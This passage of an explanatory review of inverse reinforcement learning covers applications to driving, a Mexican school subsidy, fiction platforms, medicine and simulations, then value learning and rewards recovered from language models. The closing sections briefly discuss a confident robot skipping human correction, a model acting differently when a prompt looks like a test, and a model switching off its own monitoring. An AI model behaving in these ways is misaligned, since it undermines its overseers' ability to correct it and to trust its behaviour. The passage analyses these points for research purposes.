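The taxi studies have a similar design. Rawat and Rust describe how Zhao and Liang applied adversarial IRL to taxi trajectories in Shanghai, and attribute its success to the certainty of road networks and to its goal of matching recorded routes rather than predicting behaviour after a change. Liang and colleagues later made such models easier to interpret by fitting a simple logit model to the trained network's choices. The resulting weights describe the network, so they describe the travellers only to the extent that the network does.

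Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in a racing simulator where programs given a hand-written reward for fast laps matched human speed but handled the controls quite differently. In another study, adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut safety failures by 38% compared with imitation alone. This supports using a reward as well as copying, but it doesn't test whether a reward inferred from drivers is correct. Zhuang and colleagues come closer to such a test, reporting that rewards learned by IRL guided a driving program well in scenarios outside its training data.

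In psychology, Lee et al. (2024) applied IRL to a real-time highway driving task and found that impulsive participants appeared to assign high rewards to irrational or risky situations. They suggest that the method could help explain why questionnaires and laboratory tasks often identify different people as impulsive. But a driver can end up in a risky gap between two lorries either because they enjoy the risk or because they don't think ahead. Unless the choice model allows for short-sightedness, the method will treat both kinds of driver as liking the risk.

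### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as controls, which gave economists a rare chance to check a structural model against an experiment.

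In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) fitted their model only to families who were not being paid, namely the control families and the other families before payments began in autumn 1998. The surveys recorded births, schooling, children's work and wages, parents' income and the distance to schools and cities. Todd and Wolpin then predicted how many children would attend school in the villages with payments. The final version of the study is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

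No family in the data had ever been paid for attendance, so the model had to learn how families respond to the cost of school from differences in children's wages between villages. A family that sends a child to school gives up the wage the child could have earned. If that wage is 500 pesos and the subsidy is 200, school costs the family 300 pesos. An unpaid family whose child could earn only 300 pesos faces the same trade-off, except that the paid family has 200 pesos more whichever it chooses.

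The model assumes that parents plan ahead, know the chances of failing a grade and cannot save, and that the control families didn't expect to join the programme later. The value that parents in the model place on their children's schooling includes whatever they believe about its lifelong benefits, whether or not those beliefs are correct, just as Zurcher's running costs included his beliefs about breakdowns.

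Among children aged 12 to 15, predicted attendance with the subsidy was 74.9% for girls, against an actual 74.4%, and 77.1% for boys, against an actual 76.3%. The comparison covers 223 girls and 262 boys, so chance alone could move the actual rates by five or six percentage points, and even an accurate model would not be guaranteed to match this closely.

Predicting the effect of the subsidy is harder than predicting the attendance rate. For girls, the model predicted an effect of 10.1 percentage points, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually not statistically significant. The model also tended to underpredict attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so its close match to attendance with the subsidy is probably due in part to this error cancelling an overestimate of the subsidy's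 effect. Among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though the experimental estimates for this group are imprecise.

The test is also fairly undemanding. The subsidy adds a known sum to the reward for one action and leaves the rest of the environment alone, like the roadworks that lengthened the detour and unlike the handrail that changed the chance of a fall. A successful prediction shows that the model captures roughly how money affects choices. It is only weak evidence that the model would predict how parents respond to news that schooling raises wages more than they had thought.

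Todd and Wolpin also used the model to compare policies that nobody had tried:

| Simulated policy | Effect on schooling | Cost per family |
|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy from the start of the marriage | About 0.54 more years for each child | About 26,000 pesos |
| Same money, paid only from sixth grade upwards | Gain about a quarter larger | The same |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade | Smaller average gain, but ten percentage points more children finish ninth grade | About 50% higher |
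| 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance rule | Gain about a fifth as large | Roughly ten times as high |

The experiment tested only the short-run effect of the original subsidy. The other rows depend on the model alone, and they leave out a likely side effect. If many children leave work for school, wages may rise for the children still working and draw some of those who left back to work.

Two earlier studies, which Todd and Wolpin summarise, compared structural models with models that only describe behaviour. In 1982 a firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise predicted the response from older data, and their structural model did better than a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin fitted a structural model of careers to data on men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their occupations at ages 27 to 44. It was better than the descriptive model at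 forecasting white-collar work but worse at forecasting blue-collar work. Inferring preferences therefore doesn't always improve a forecast, even one that reaches well beyond the data.

### Readers of serialised fiction

In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) analysed 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform. Readers could pay for the next episode, wait until it became free or quit. The model's state included the text of the chapters. The researchers estimated that two groups did most of the reading, one that paid to continue and one that waited. In their simulations, free access could increase a reader's later purchases, and longer waits could shift reading towards paid episodes.

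The study assumes rational expectations, although authors often write cliffhangers to raise hopes that the next episode does not meet. If readers pay because they expect too much, the model will overestimate how much they enjoy the episodes, though it may still predict sales correctly.

Rawat and Rust say that this study and the Mexican one predicted how a treatment group in a field experiment would behave. This study's abstract describes simulated policies and mentions no experiment, so the claim rests on their account. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, provides some independent evidence from real cuts in waiting times, covering 10,000 series and over a million users on a US-based platform. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading. These results agree with the simulations in showing that waiting times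 affect how much people pay, but they don't test the model's numerical predictions.

### Medicine and the meaning of a rare treatment

Physicians know more about the risks of drugs than most walkers know about ice, and their job is to avoid harm. Treatment records might therefore seem ideal for inferring hazards. But physicians also avoid treatments for reasons that have nothing to do with harm:

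| Why a treatment is rare | Possible sign in the records | Change that would increase its use |
|---|---|---|
| It is harmful | Physicians avoid it most in patients prone to the side effect | A way to prevent the side effect |
| It is costly | Its use varies with patients' insurance | A lower price |
| It is unavailable | Its use stops in one hospital or on one date | A new delivery |
| It is out of fashion | Its use varies with when physicians trained | A new guideline |

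A method that infers constraints relies only on how rarely an action occurs. Suppose that none of 200 patients received a drug that a model without constraints expects 5% of them to receive. By the formula used for the frozen pond, assuming a ban on the drug makes the records about 28,500 times as probable as they are without one. The figure is the same whether the drug damages kidneys or the pharmacy stopped stocking it. To tell these causes apart, an analyst needs a record of what each physician could have prescribed and who would have paid for it.

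The opposite error is possible with drugs that physicians use often. Suppose a drug cuts the chance of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases. Physicians give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and to none of 400 mild ones, who have a 2% chance of dying. On average, 30% of the treated patients die and about 3% of the untreated ones. If the records leave out severity, the drug looks ten times as deadly as no treatment. An analyst who assumes that physicians believe those figures will conclude that they care very little about deaths, even though they are giving a useful drug to the patients who need it.

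Patients' preferences differ too. Some accept severe side effects for a chance of living longer, and others would rather have an easier time. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, propose a method that could separate such preferences from rules that apply to everybody. *MOCI* repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how likely each recorded history is to come from each of several groups.
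2. Fit a separate reward to each group by maximum entropy.
3. Add bans shared by all the groups one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does.

MOCI's developers name cancer treatment as a future use, but so far have tested the method only on small simulated grids. In the main example, ten travellers preferred grass, ten preferred rocks and none could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some harmless squares that neither group had reason to visit. With medical records, the equivalent mistake would be to infer that a drug is dangerous because doctors rarely prescribe it.

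On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in locating the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Modelling two groups doesn't seem to explain this advantage. In a separate comparison over 50 runs, the error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. The analyst must also choose the number of groups in advance. The method handles only absolute bans, so a dose limit that physicians occasionally exceed for good reason would not count as a constraint.

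None of these studies tested an inferred medical reward on new patients. Hao and colleagues ran their sepsis study in a simulator with a known reward. Van der Laan and colleagues reanalysed real survey answers about doctor visits, but their predictions about barring early visits have not been tested against a real ban.

### Checking a reward against a known one

A correct prediction is indirect evidence that an inferred reward is right. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one would be better, but this requires agents whose rewards someone has set.

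Experiments on animals can come close to this. An experimenter can keep a rat thirsty, put water in one arm of a maze and a mild shock in another, and give an analyst only the rat's movements. The recovered reward should be high at the water and low at the shock, and the value of the water should fall once the rat has drunk. But the rat must first find out where the shock is, so its movements on the first few visits would suggest that it doesn't mind shocks, just as walkers who don't know about the ice appear not to mind falling.

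In simulations the analyst knows how every agent chooses. *Identifying Correlates of Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Simulation Models* (Dadgostari, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) simulated 4,000 residents of Charlottesville, Virginia, during 75 days of a Covid-like epidemic. The agents decided whether to stay at home, wear a mask or keep their distance, depending on how many infected or masked people they had encountered. Some were more risk-averse than others.

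IRL summarised each agent's decisions as a reward with 440 weights. Programs that sorted agents by attributes such as age or attitude to risk did significantly better with these rewards than with the raw decisions. The rewards were useful even though the method described the agents as maximising future reward, when they chose by a fixed formula, with no planning or long-term aims.

### Learning human values from behaviour

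In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes applying the same kind of inference to human values in general. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, quotes its three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them ultimately from human behaviour.

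*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on these ideas from 2017, describes a simple plan that people discussed in the mid-2010s, which was to use IRL to infer a reward from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. People recognised at the time that it was naive. One response, in 2016, was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, later called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot act together to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The person can teach the robot, and the robot can act in ways that draw out more information.

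An example shows why uncertainty might make a machine safer. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 if the owner always allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. Acting at once is better only when the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time.

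The benefit of waiting disappears when the robot is too confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 99%, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.9, so it acts. Rohin Shah argues that this is a serious problem only if the robot's confidence is misplaced, because a robot that correctly knows what people want has less need of correction.

Misspecification can easily produce misplaced confidence. When half the walkers at the icy crossing don't know about the ice, 1,000 mornings of data give an estimated D of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2, although the real D is 40. More mornings only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Russell proposes that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, and should consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones fit badly. This helps when the errors show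 up as a bad fit, as they would if the log followed the same walkers over time, but not when a wrong explanation fits perfectly. Rohin Shah adds that the necessary calculations may not be feasible.

Everyday behaviour is also hard to interpret because most actions belong to long plans. He gives the example of writing his summary without considering whether to become a fireman. An observer who assumed he had weighed every career that morning would draw a false conclusion about his attitude to firefighting, just as a robot can misjudge a shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

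Assistance games never became a standard way to train AI systems. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022 developers usually took a cruder approach, training a reward model on people's stated preferences and then training a neural network to score well on it. To train the reward model, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit the logit rule to their choices. This avoids having to model long plans, but an analyst still can't tell whether a rater chose an answer because it was true or because it sounded true.

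### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to the trained models, as in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* and *Learning from Failures*. What researchers can infer from a model's outputs depends on how its developer trained it.

In a common form of training on human feedback, the developer maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence from the model as it was before. If the training succeeds completely, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes proportional to

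π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ),

where π₀ is the earlier model. This is the logit rule with an extra factor for what the model already tended to say. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is therefore λ times the change in their log odds.

Suppose a model chooses between a cautious answer and a bold one, it now gives the cautious answer 60% of the time, and λ is 0.1. The table shows how the inferred reward depends on the earlier model.

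| Cautious answers before training | Cautious answers now | Reward for caution relative to boldness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +0.18 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.04 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.10 |

The finished model behaves the same in every row, but in the last row the training rewarded boldness. An analyst who has only the finished model cannot tell these cases apart. The analyst can recover what the training rewarded by also using the earlier model, if λ is known and the training came close to its optimum.

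Even then, a model's outputs leave one number undetermined for each prompt, as a log of behaviour does for each state. The recovered reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but it cannot show whether the model prefers one prompt to another. This matters when a model works as an agent and can influence which situations it meets next. Its choices between actions that lead to different situations are evidence of which situations it prefers, but interpreting them requires knowing what the model expects each action to do.

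A language model's refusal can reflect its beliefs or its preferences. A model that won't explain how to open a lock may estimate that half the people who ask are burglars and treat helping one as a minor harm, or it may estimate that only one in 100 is a burglar and treat helping one as 50 times as bad. Telling the model that the user is a locksmith should change its answer more readily in the first case. Such experiments are much easier with language models than with people, since an analyst can repeat the same prompt thousands of times and change one fact. However, the new fact has to change the model's beliefs, and the model may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test.

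A recovered reward can thus help predict a model's answers to similar prompts, or reveal that training rewarded something the developer didn't intend. It doesn't show that the model represents this reward internally or pursues it, since the agents in the simulated epidemic did neither. It is least reliable for actions the model has never had the opportunity to take. If no recorded task allowed a model to switch off its own monitoring, for example, the fitted reward can only extrapolate from the model's other choices.
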